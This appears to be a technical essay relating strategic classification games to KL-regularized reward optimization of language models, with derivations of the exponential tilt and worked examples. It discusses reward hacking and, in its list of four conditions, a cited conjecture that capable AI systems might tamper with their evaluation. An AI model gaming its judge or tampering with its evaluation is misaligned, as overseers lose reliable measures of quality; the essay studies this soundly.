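# Strategic classification as a model of KL-regularized reward optimization

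## Gaming a classifier and training against a judge

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning theory that deals with people who know how a classifier will judge them. A designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on measured features, and people change their features to win acceptance when it is worth the effort. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives everyday examples: borrowers open or close accounts to improve their credit scores, and website owners rework their pages to climb the search rankings.

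Developers of large language models (programs that generate text) face a similar problem. They train a model to produce responses that score well with a judge, often a second model fitted to human preferences, and they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. That penalty looks like the manipulation cost in the first problem. If it works the same way, people who design judges can draw on a decade of results about published classifiers, but if it doesn't, some of those results will mislead them. To find out, we need to state both problems exactly.

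### The classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions office could select students well by counting books, as long as parents didn't know about the rule. Once they did, they could buy books that nobody reads, since books are fairly cheap, and the count would then carry little information about the child. This is a case of Goodhart's law. In the original 1975 version, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keeping the rule secret is a common defence, but Hardt and colleagues consider it weak because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

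The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Each agent in a population has original features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 or −1. For an agent with original features x, presenting features y has a manipulation cost c(x,y) ≥ 0. The game proceeds as follows.

1. Jury, who knows the population, the true labels and the costs, publishes a classifier f. It assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features.
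2. Contestant, who knows all of this and has seen f, chooses for each x the features Δ(x) to present.

Jury's payoff is the share of the population for which f(Δ(x)) = h(x). The label on the right belongs to the original x: a family that buys forty books has not changed its child, and Jury gets no credit for accepting the purchase. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x,Δ(x)). Nothing links one x to another in that average, so each x amounts to a separate agent who solves a private problem:

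Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x,y).

When c(x,x) = 0, an agent whose original features already pass gains nothing by moving. An agent whose features fail gets −1 by staying and 1 − c(x,y) by moving to some y that passes, so moving is better exactly when c(x,y) < 2. The 2 is the difference between +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A rejected agent therefore finds the passing y with the smallest c(x,y), moves there if that value is less than 2, and otherwise stays. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent also stays.

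Suppose each extra book costs 0.04, the school accepts households with at least 100 books, and the children it wants are exactly those whose families owned 100 or more before anyone published a rule. A household with 60 books buys 40 more for 1.6 and ends with 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is better than the −1 it would get if rejected. A household with 50 would have to spend exactly 2, which would leave it no better off, so it doesn't buy. Every household with 51 to 99 books therefore buys enough to be accepted, and if a fifth of the population falls in that range, Jury's payoff drops from 1 to 0.8. A household with 51 books spends 1.96 to end up only 0.04 better off.

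Later work keeps the same structure. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), for example, adds a positive parameter that sets the trade-off between the classification result and the cost. If a weight w multiplies the cost, the cut-off in the argument above changes from 2 to 2/w, so agents move further when w is small. Hardt and colleagues also define a harder version of the game, in which Jury knows the cost function but must learn the true labels from examples.

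### Why commitment matters

A school that foresees the book-buying can allow for it, for instance by setting a higher bar. The solution concept of the game builds this foresight in. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a strategy; the other, the follower, sees the commitment and then responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond optimally to it. For Jury this means the classifier f with the highest value of

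Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ],

where Δ changes whenever f does. Ordinary supervised learning leaves that dependence out and picks f as though Δ(x) were always x.

The ability to commit can help a player even when it looks like a handicap. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a game in which each player has two moves. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

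| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, U gives the leader a higher payoff than D whatever the follower does. The follower can see this and plays L, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to D first, the follower's best response is R and the leader gets 2. The commitment must be irrevocable and visible to the follower. If the leader only announced D, she would gain a further 1 by switching back to U, and the follower, knowing this, would play L. A leader who can commit to a random mixture does better still. If she plays D with probability slightly above one half, the follower still prefers R, and she can bring her expected payoff as close to 2.5 as she likes.

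Frankel and Kartik describe a similar temptation for a designer who predicts a hidden trait from something observable that agents can inflate, some more easily than others. A designer who keeps re-estimating the rule on fresh data may settle at a fixed point, where the rule is the best one for the data it produces. In their illustration, the fixed-point rule has a sensitivity of 0.7 to the observable, while the best rule to commit to has a sensitivity of 0.6. At 0.6, agents inflate less, so the data are more informative and accuracy improves on balance. But a regression on those data would give a coefficient of about 0.75. A designer who cannot commit will raise the sensitivity in response and lose the gain in accuracy.

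This result holds only if agents differ in their ability to game. Frankel and Kartik point out that manipulation can leave the designer's information intact when agents with more of the trait also find it easier to raise the observable, and the designer wants to treat those agents better. In that case, commitment does not improve accuracy.

### Training against a judge

A language model answers a prompt by randomly choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. A model can therefore be treated as a probability distribution over responses, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) do in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score). This distribution is called the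 policy, π, and π(y|q) is the probability of response y to prompt q. The reference policy, π0, is the distribution before optimization against the judge, typically that of a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The judge assigns each response a score r(q,y). The judge designer wants true quality, u(q,y), which the score measures imperfectly.

Throughout, x means an agent's original features, q means a prompt, and y means what the judge sees, which is the presented features in the classification game and a response in the language-model problem. Papers on language models use different notation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses x for the prompt, and Korbak and colleagues use x for the response.

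Rafailov and colleagues also describe the usual way to build a judge. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a scoring model on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that a person prefers y1 to y2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(q,y1) − r(q,y2)])).

On this scale a lead of 1 in the score corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.73.

The standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

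KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|q) · log( π(y|q) / π0(y|q) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y and the logarithm is natural, so that the unit is the nat. In words: take the logarithm of how much likelier a response is under the policy than under the reference, and average it over responses that the policy produces. The result is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the policy ever produces a response to which the reference gives probability zero. The order of the arguments matters. The version in use here averages under the policy in training, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it the reverse KL. A response that the policy has dropped altogether contributes nothing to the sum.

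With these pieces the training problem, for each prompt, is to choose π to maximize

E[r(q,y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E averages over responses from π. The weight β is an exchange rate: one nat of departure from the reference costs β units of score. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, is the optimization pressure.

In practice, developers apply the penalty at each token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the divergence between distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts β times the difference in log-probability at every token and adds the judge's score once, at the end.

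Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even with a perfect judge, because variety doesn't raise the expected score. They cite reports of such degeneration in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, among other tasks. Rafailov and colleagues add that an imperfect judge's score is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

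### The exponential tilt

The training problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full. Fix a prompt and drop q from the notation. Write J(π) for the objective and put both of its terms under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ].

Take −β outside the sum and absorb the score into the logarithm, using r(y)/β = log exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

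The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum,

Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

and, provided Z is finite, divide by it:

π⋆(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now replace the square brackets with Z·π⋆(y). The probabilities π(y) sum to 1, so the factor Z leaves the sum as a constant:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π⋆).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when the divergence is zero. To see that a KL divergence cannot be negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Summing over the responses with π(y) > 0,

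−KL(π‖π⋆) = Σ π(y)·log( π⋆(y)/π(y) ) ≤ Σ [ π⋆(y) − π(y) ] ≤ 0,

and equality throughout requires π = π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique optimum and the best attainable value is β·log Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls this distribution the exponential tilt. The same paper records a useful by-product of the derivation: any other policy falls short of the best value by exactly β·KL(π‖π⋆).

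*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference policy answers a political prompt with a left-leaning response with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The judge scores them 1 and 2, and β = 1. The unnormalized weights are 0.9·e ≈ 2.446 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739, which sum to Z ≈ 3.185. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The table compares this optimum with three other policies, using the formulas above.

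| Policy | Probability of the neutral response | Expected score | KL from the reference (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Neutral response only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The judge scores the neutral response higher, but the optimal policy gives the left-leaning one more than three-quarters of the time. Shifting more probability to the neutral response would raise the score, but would increase the KL penalty by more.

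The formula for π⋆ also has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues interpret π0 as a prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the judge, and π⋆ as the posterior. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this interpretation to sample approximately from the posterior of a model whose parameters they cannot train.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves a statement about odds:

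π⋆(y2)/π⋆(y1) = [ π0(y2)/π0(y1) ] · exp( [r(y2) − r(y1)]/β ).

Optimization multiplies the reference odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in score and on β. In the example, the odds of a neutral response go from 1:9 to e:9. Scores of 0 and 1 would have the same effect as scores of 1 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

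The odds formula also shows that the neutral response becomes more likely as the pressure rises. With the same two responses, its probability is 0.45 at λ = 2, 0.86 at λ = 4 and more than 0.999 at λ = 10. In the limit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those that the reference can produce. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero, because the exponential factor only multiplies that probability. Exact zeros are unusual in language models, but whole responses can have extremely small probabilities, which the exponential factor has to offset. A response with reference probability e^(−100) needs a score advantage of about 100β to become as likely as one that the reference produces almost every time.

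## How the parts of the two games correspond

Wang and colleagues model the tuning of a language model as a Stackelberg game in which whoever supplies the judge moves first and the language model responds. The other parts in the table come from the classification game.

| Part | Strategic classification | Optimization against a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Jury, who publishes a classifier f | The judge designer, who commits to a judge r(q,y) |
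| Follower | Contestant, who chooses features for each agent to present | The optimization procedure, which produces a policy π |
| Starting point | An agent's original features x | The reference policy π0 |
| Gain | Acceptance instead of rejection, worth 2 | A higher score; the reward gap G if responses simply pass or fail |
| Cost | c(x,y) | β·KL(π‖π0) |
| What the leader wants | Decisions that match the label of the original features, h(x) | Responses with high true quality, u(q,y) |

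The two leaders, Jury and the judge designer, match well. Both commit to a rule before the follower moves, and neither has to publish what she really values. Jury may choose an f that differs from h, just as the judge designer may choose an r that differs from u.

The gains match less closely. Jury decides who passes but not how much passing is worth, because the value of a school place depends on the family. A judge designer chooses the size of the scores as well as their order. She can also reward partial progress, whereas a household that buys ten books and still falls below the threshold gets no credit for them.

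### A point and a distribution

An agent moves from a single point, x, to another, Δ(x), while a policy changes from one distribution over responses to another. π0 therefore corresponds most naturally to the whole population of agents, and the probability of a response corresponds to the share of agents who have certain features. The prompt, which the policy cannot change, determines which population the judge faces.

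This match fails at the level of the individual. Households with 60 books all have the same features and costs, so either all of them buy or none do, whereas a policy moves only part of its probability. In the political example, the probability of the left-leaning response fell from 0.90 to 0.77, although the same scores and β applied to all of that 0.90. We also can't tell which 0.13 moved, because the two distributions give only totals. Since c(x,y) is the cost of a particular move, it is not obvious that any such cost could reproduce the KL penalty.

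All-or-nothing responses describe people poorly, too. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that fully informed, rational agents who respond to a cutoff leave an empty region just below it. Lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for prime-rate loans, on a scale from 300 to 850, yet scores in a 2003 dataset are distributed continuously, with no such gap. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a "noisy response" model, in which each agent reacts to a slightly perturbed copy of the classifier and the population as a whole responds smoothly.

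The exponential tilt is also smooth, in that for any positive β, a small change in the scores makes a small change in the probabilities. This smoothness comes from the KL penalty and is present even at the exact optimum, whereas in the noisy-response model it comes from agents' imperfect reactions and fades as the noise shrinks.

### Deception and improvement

Jury earns credit for a correct decision about the original x. This assumes that true outcomes stay the same when features change, which *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies as a key assumption in the field and relaxes. The assumption suits unread books but fits education in general much less well, as an example from *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows. A student has a test and homework. She can cheat on the test, look up the homework answers online,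 or study, which raises both marks. The teacher wants her to study but sees only the marks.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalize this distinction as the average true label after agents respond to a classifier minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the classifier incentivizes improvement; otherwise it incentivizes gaming. The sign depends on whether the behaviour that the classifier rewards causes the true label to improve. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who respond become better engineers. If skill merely leads people to contribute, the extra contributions don't change their skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that incentivize improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference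 problem.

For a language model this causal question is easy when the response is itself the product. The user receives y, and u(q,y) is the quality of y, whatever the reference policy would have written instead. There is no child behind the books. Carried over to a policy, the definition of Miller and colleagues becomes

I = E[u(q,y)] under π⋆ − E[u(q,y)] under π0.

Knowing u remains hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimization toward responses with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility, and gives repetitive or overly verbose answers as examples. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, applies the idea to pairs of outputs. The judge is reliable for a pair if it ranks the two outputs in the same order as true quality does. If it reverses that order, optimization favours the worse output.

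Both things can happen in one run of training. The table gives an invented example with β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | True quality | Probability after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague but correct | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Clear and correct | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Clear but wrong | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |

The average score rises from 1.40 to 1.64, while average true quality stays at 1.00. I is therefore zero, so the judge counts as incentivizing gaming, even though the best response has become much more likely. If the wrong answer had a true quality of 0.5, average true quality would rise from 1.10 to 1.16, and the same judge would count as incentivizing improvement, even though the wrong answer would gain the same amount of probability.

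Kleinberg and Raghavan's student puts her effort wherever it raises her grade most. The optimization procedure instead keeps the reference odds between responses with equal scores. The two clear responses therefore stay at 1:1, and the reference policy alone determines how much of the gain is honest.

A leader who mistakes improvement for deception can be too strict. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares the classifier that best predicts agents' original labels with the one that best predicts their labels after they move. When there is a single feature and the chance of a positive label rises with it, the best bar for predicting the labels after the move is never higher than the best bar for predicting the original labels. Neither is lower than the bar that would be best if nobody moved.

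In the book example, a school that regards all purchases as deception can restore perfect accuracy by raising its bar from 100 books to 149. A household with 100 books then buys 49 for 1.96 and gets in, while one with 99 would have to spend exactly 2 and buys none. If the books do educate the children, so that any household with 100 has a qualified child, a bar of 100 makes no errors and leads every household with 51 to 99 books to buy enough to qualify. The bar of 149 is equally accurate but gives those households no reason to buy anything.

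A population that can do both is a closer match for a language model, and part of Naggita's (2026) thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, covers classifying such agents. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a more pessimistic result for AI systems. In their model, quality has many dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all of them. They conclude that dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than under the designer's ideal division, and usually get less. The argument depends on the fixed budget, because effort spent on one dimension is unavailable for the others. The KL-regularized problem has no such budget, and optimizing for a judge that measures only clarity may also raise accuracy if the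 reference policy's clear answers tend to be accurate.

### Who sets the cost

A household pays for books with its own money, at prices the school doesn't control. Hardt and colleagues give a similar example from their experiments on review spam, where a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. They say the cost function should ideally capture the ground truth. By contrast, the trainer chooses β. If she sets it to zero, the objective makes no reference to the original model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes.

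The value of β means nothing until we know the scale of the scores. Multiply every score by a positive number k:

E[k·r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = k·( E[r] − (β/k)·KL(π‖π0) ).

The factor k in front of the bracket does not change which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. The best policy depends only on the ratio r/β. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) makes the same point about a related penalty that compares outcomes rather than policies, and concludes that β = 1 cannot be universally interpreted as a balanced setting.

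In Wang and colleagues' political example, replacing the scores 1 and 2 with 0 and 3 raises the probability of the neutral response from 0.23 to 0.69. The trainer could have achieved the same result by keeping the original scores and setting β to 1/3, since the odds are e³:9 either way. With more than two responses, the designer can change the relative spacing between scores as well as their overall scale, while changing β affects only the scale.

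A trainer can also change the ratio by accident. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers sampling methods that over-represent rewarded outputs by a factor α. Without a correction, this multiplies the reward term by α but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty's effective weight falls to 1/α of its intended value. In an experiment with α above 1, the modified objective kept rising, while the intended objective peaked around step 70 and then fell.

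If one person sets β and another designs the judge, the designer can undo any β by inflating the scores. Wang and colleagues prevent this by confining scores to the range from 0 to B, and they prove that the KL divergence is then at most of order B/β. The exact optimum allows a short derivation. Taking logarithms in the tilt formula gives

log( π⋆(y)/π0(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z,

and averaging over responses from π⋆ gives

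KL(π⋆‖π0) = E[r]/β − log Z.

The average score cannot exceed B, and Z is at least 1 when no score is negative, so the divergence is at most B/β. With B = 2 and β = 0.5, the divergence is at most 4 nats, however the designer arranges the scores.

The trainer could instead drop β and limit the divergence directly. Kleinberg and Raghavan note a similar equivalence in their model, where for every penalty per unit of effort, some fixed effort budget produces the same behaviour. Under a KL budget, inflating the scores doesn't change which policy is best, because the same policies remain available and are ranked in the same order. Some evidence suggests that distance is the quantity to watch. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's distance from its starting point.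 A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance on the same curve of gold score against distance.

Unlike the price of a book, neither a cap nor a budget is imposed from outside. The best candidate for an outside constraint is π0, but the trainer has some power over that too, because she can stop partway, make the current policy the new reference and start again. One round at weight β leads to a policy proportional to π0·exp(r/β). A second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so the policy becomes proportional to π0·exp(2r/β). After k rounds the result is the tilt for weight β/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiments the judge's scores roughly followed this prediction, but true reward was significantly higher with resets than without, which the formula for the optimum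 cannot explain.

A trainer cannot specify any reference policy she likes. If she could, she would specify one that already gives the best responses and skip the training. Earlier training determines which responses the reference policy makes likely or unlikely, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from those probabilities.

Part of the literature on strategic classification concerns "social burden", which Jagadeesan and colleagues define as the expected cost that deserving agents must incur to be accepted. The household that buys 49 pointless books to meet the raised threshold bears such a burden. The term β·KL(π‖π0) imposes no cost on anyone, so results about social burden have no direct counterpart for language models.

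### A follower without intentions

The follower is strategic in the sense that it behaves as if it were choosing the best response to the judge. A developer runs a procedure that searches for the policy with the highest penalized score, and the same procedure would arrive at a different policy if the judge were different. The trained model need not want a high score or represent the judge in any way. Wang and Huang defend this reading with the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a model of this kind should be evaluated by its predictions, whether or not anyone literally performs the maximization.

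*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps identify the follower more exactly. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers are agents, because they would have built a different thermostat had they known. In reinforcement learning, the paper classifies the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once it is frozen. The table therefore lists the optimization procedure as the follower, not the language model.

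It is doubtful that people best-respond. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes long-standing criticisms of the rational representative agent in macroeconomics and sociology. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion*, applicants who fear losses may pass up manipulation that would benefit them, and others may manipulate more than they need to. The assumption better fits an algorithm written to maximize the KL-regularized reward, although the algorithm may also stop short of the maximum.

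### Four conditions

The correspondence rests on four conditions, and real systems may fail any of them.

1. The judge stays fixed during optimization. If the designer retrains it on the policy's latest responses, the order of play may reverse, and Wang and colleagues cite several papers that treat the policy as the leader.
2. The policy reaches the exact optimum, π⋆. Fine-tuning only approximates it. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change its responses to another.
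3. The designer knows π0 and β, just as Jury knows the population and the costs. For a language model, π0 is far too large to write out, but a designer with access to the model can sample from it, and Wang and colleagues choose their scores on the basis of such samples.
4. The policy can affect the score only through its responses. It cannot alter the judge or tamper with the record of scores. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of capability would stop gaming the evaluation from within and start to degrade the evaluation system itself. Neither c(x,y) nor β·KL(π‖π0) sets a price on that.

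## What kind of manipulation cost the KL penalty is

In the classification game, c(x,y) is an agent's cost of moving from x to y, while the KL penalty applies to the whole policy at once. To compare them, we can add up the costs c(x,y) across a population of agents whose moves turn one distribution into another. No choice of c reproduces the KL penalty if all agents with the same features face the same costs, but one choice reproduces it exactly if each agent has its own random costs.

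### The cost of moving a population

In a large population, a share π0(x) of the agents starts at response x, and a share t(x,y) starts at x and ends at y. Summing t(x,y) over y gives π0(x), and summing it over x gives π(y), where π is the new distribution. The total cost is Σ t(x,y)·c(x,y). Many plans t lead from π0 to the same π, and the transport cost T(π0,π) is the smallest total cost among them.

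Suppose the follower pays this transport cost instead of the KL penalty. It then chooses π to maximize E[r(y)] − T(π0,π). Choosing π and then the cheapest plan amounts to choosing the plan directly, so the follower maximizes

Σ t(x,y)·[ r(y) − c(x,y) ],

and the only remaining constraint is that the shares starting at each x add up to π0(x). Each starting point is therefore a separate problem. The best solution sends everyone at x to the y with the highest r(y) − c(x,y), and the follower's best value is

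V_T = Σ π0(x) · max over y of [ r(y) − c(x,y) ].

This is Contestant's payoff in the game of Hardt and colleagues, with scores in place of +1 and −1. Under the KL penalty, the best value is the one derived earlier:

V_KL = β·log Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

For a single judge, the two values can be equal even though the behaviour differs. In the political example (reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, scores 1 and 2, β = 1), V_KL is 1.16. If moving from the left-leaning response to the neutral one costs 0.935, V_T is 0.9·(2 − 0.935) + 0.1·2, which is also 1.16. Everyone at the left-leaning response then moves, because the gain of 1 exceeds the cost, whereas the KL-regularized policy shifts only 0.13 of its probability.

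The values would have to agree for every judge, not just one. The policies would then agree too, because the derivative of the best value with respect to a response's score equals the probability of that response. (Raising r(y) slightly adds π(y) times the increase, and readjusting the policy adds only a second-order amount.) *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives this relation for general regularized choice problems and calls it the generalized Williams–Daly–Zachary relation.

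With a finite set of responses, no cost c(x,y) can pass this test, though none of the papers cited here states the result in this form. For a given x, the maximum of r(y) − c(x,y) over y is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the scores. V_T is an average of such maxima, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and the probabilities do not change within a flat piece. V_KL, by contrast, is curved. If the designer raises the score of y alone, the probability of y rises at the rate π(y)·(1 − π(y))/β, which is positive as long as π(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

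### Similar responses, impossible responses and small incentives

A transport cost can charge less for a small edit than for a complete rewrite, in the same way that one book costs less than forty. The KL penalty cannot. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference policy answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.25 and "Sydney" with probability 0.25. Shifting 0.1 from the first answer to the second changes only the phrasing. Shifting 0.1 from the first to the third produces more false answers. Both shifts have a KL divergence of

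0.4·log(0.4/0.5) + 0.35·log(0.35/0.25) ≈ 0.029 nats,

because the formula contains only the probabilities of the responses and nothing about their content.

The two costs also differ for responses that never occur under π0. A household with 100 books can buy 49 more even if no household in the original population owned 149. The KL penalty rules out the equivalent moves because it is infinite for them. For other responses it is finite but can be large. A policy that always gives response y has a divergence of −log π0(y), the surprisal of y, no matter how π0 spreads the rest of its probability.

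Small shifts, on the other hand, are almost free under the KL penalty. Move a small probability δ from a response with reference probability p to one with reference probability q, and use log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2:

(p − δ)·log(1 − δ/p) ≈ −δ + δ²/(2p),

(q + δ)·log(1 + δ/q) ≈ δ + δ²/(2q).

The first-order terms in δ cancel, so the divergence is approximately (δ²/2)·(1/p + 1/q). Halving the shift therefore reduces the penalty to about a quarter, whereas a fixed cost per move would reduce it only to half.

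This difference changes how the follower reacts to weak incentives. Moving probability δ to a response with a score advantage of G gains G·δ, which exceeds any fixed multiple of δ² when δ is small enough. Under the KL penalty, even the slightest advantage therefore moves the policy, and the pass rate starts to rise as soon as the judge prefers a passing response. With a cost of 1 per move, the policy stays the same until G exceeds 1. The table shows both cases for the reference probabilities of the political example.

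| Reward gap G | Share that moves at a cost of 1 per move | Net shift under the KL penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.132 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.758 |

The range of incentives that have no effect can be narrow. A household with 99 books needs only one more to pass, so it adds one as soon as admission is worth more than 0.04. In general, if m is the lowest manipulation cost of any useful move in the population, a reward gap below m changes nothing. When features are continuous and some agents are arbitrarily close to the bar, m is zero and the range disappears. This suggests that variation among agents can provide some of the smoothing that a single fixed cost cannot.

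### A price for surprisal and a bonus for entropy

The logarithm in the KL divergence is a difference, log π(y) − log π0(y), which lets us split the penalty into two parts:

β·KL(π‖π0) = β·Σ π(y)·[−log π0(y)] − β·Σ π(y)·[−log π(y)].

The first sum is the average surprisal of the policy's responses. The second is the entropy of the policy, H(π), a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and log N for a policy that gives N responses equally often. The training objective becomes

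Σ π(y)·[ r(y) + β·log π0(y) ] + β·H(π).

Every response thus has a fixed penalty of β per nat of surprisal, and the policy as a whole receives a bonus of β per nat of entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) uses the same rearrangement. It adds the logarithm of each option's prior probability to that option's payoff, which turns a formula with the shape of the exponential tilt into an ordinary logit model, where an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its payoff.

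In the political example, the left-leaning response has a price of 0.105 and the neutral one a price of 2.303. Subtracting these prices from the scores leaves 0.895 for the left-leaning response and −0.303 for the neutral one. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy would always give the left-leaning response, even though the judge prefers the neutral one. With the bonus, the optimal policy has an average price of 0.615 and a bonus of 0.542, and the difference is the KL divergence of 0.073. Under the reference policy, the average price and the bonus are both 0.325, so the penalty is zero.

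The price of a response does not depend on where the probability came from. Hardt and colleagues describe manipulation costs with a similar property. They consider situations in which an agent can assign a cost g(x) to each state x, independently of how it got there, and pays only the additional cost of a move:

c(x,y) = max{ 0, g(y) − g(x) }.

The cost of buying books has this form. We can also set the cost g to β times surprisal. Moving from the left-leaning response to the neutral one then costs 2.303 − 0.105 = 2.197, which is the logarithm of 9. If all agents face this cost, none move when the reward gap is below 2.197, and all move when it is above. Under the KL penalty, a gap of 2.197 makes the two responses equally likely, because multiplying odds of 1:9 by 9 gives 1:1. The surprisal cost therefore puts the switch at the same reward gap as the KL penalty does, but the KL penalty also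 includes an entropy bonus, which makes the switch gradual.

### A population with private costs

A group of agents can respond gradually even when each makes an all-or-nothing choice, if they switch at different points. Jagadeesan and colleagues achieved this by adding noise to each agent's view of the classifier. The construction below lets agents see the classifier exactly and varies their manipulation costs instead.

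It uses the Gumbel distribution, which economists also call the type 1 extreme value distribution. If U is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then −log(−log U) is a standard Gumbel number. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) gives this formula for sampling whole sequences. According to *Fast-MWEM* (2026), the mean is Euler's constant, γ ≈ 0.577, and the variance is about 1.64.

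The Gumbel-max trick uses these numbers to choose among options, each with a positive weight θ(i). It adds an independent Gumbel number to each log θ(i) and picks the option with the largest total, so option i is chosen with probability θ(i)/Σθ. The largest total also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σθ (*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, 2021), so its mean is log Σθ + γ.

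We now assume that the set of responses is finite and that each response has positive reference probability. The identities come from the papers cited here, but we derive the equivalence ourselves.

1. Each agent draws an independent standard Gumbel number ε(y) for every response y. Its private cost of being at y is g(y) = −β·[log π0(y) + ε(y)].
2. Before there is a judge, each agent settles at its cheapest response, x. This is the response with the largest log π0(y) + ε(y). By the Gumbel-max trick with weights π0(y), which sum to 1, the starting points have the distribution π0.
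3. The judge designer publishes r. Moving from x to y costs an agent g(y) − g(x), which is never negative because x is its cheapest response.
4. Each agent chooses the y that maximizes r(y) − g(y) + g(x). Since g(x) is the same whatever y it chooses, it picks the y with the largest r(y)/β + log π0(y) + ε(y). The trick now applies with weights π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so the final distribution is π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the exponential tilt.

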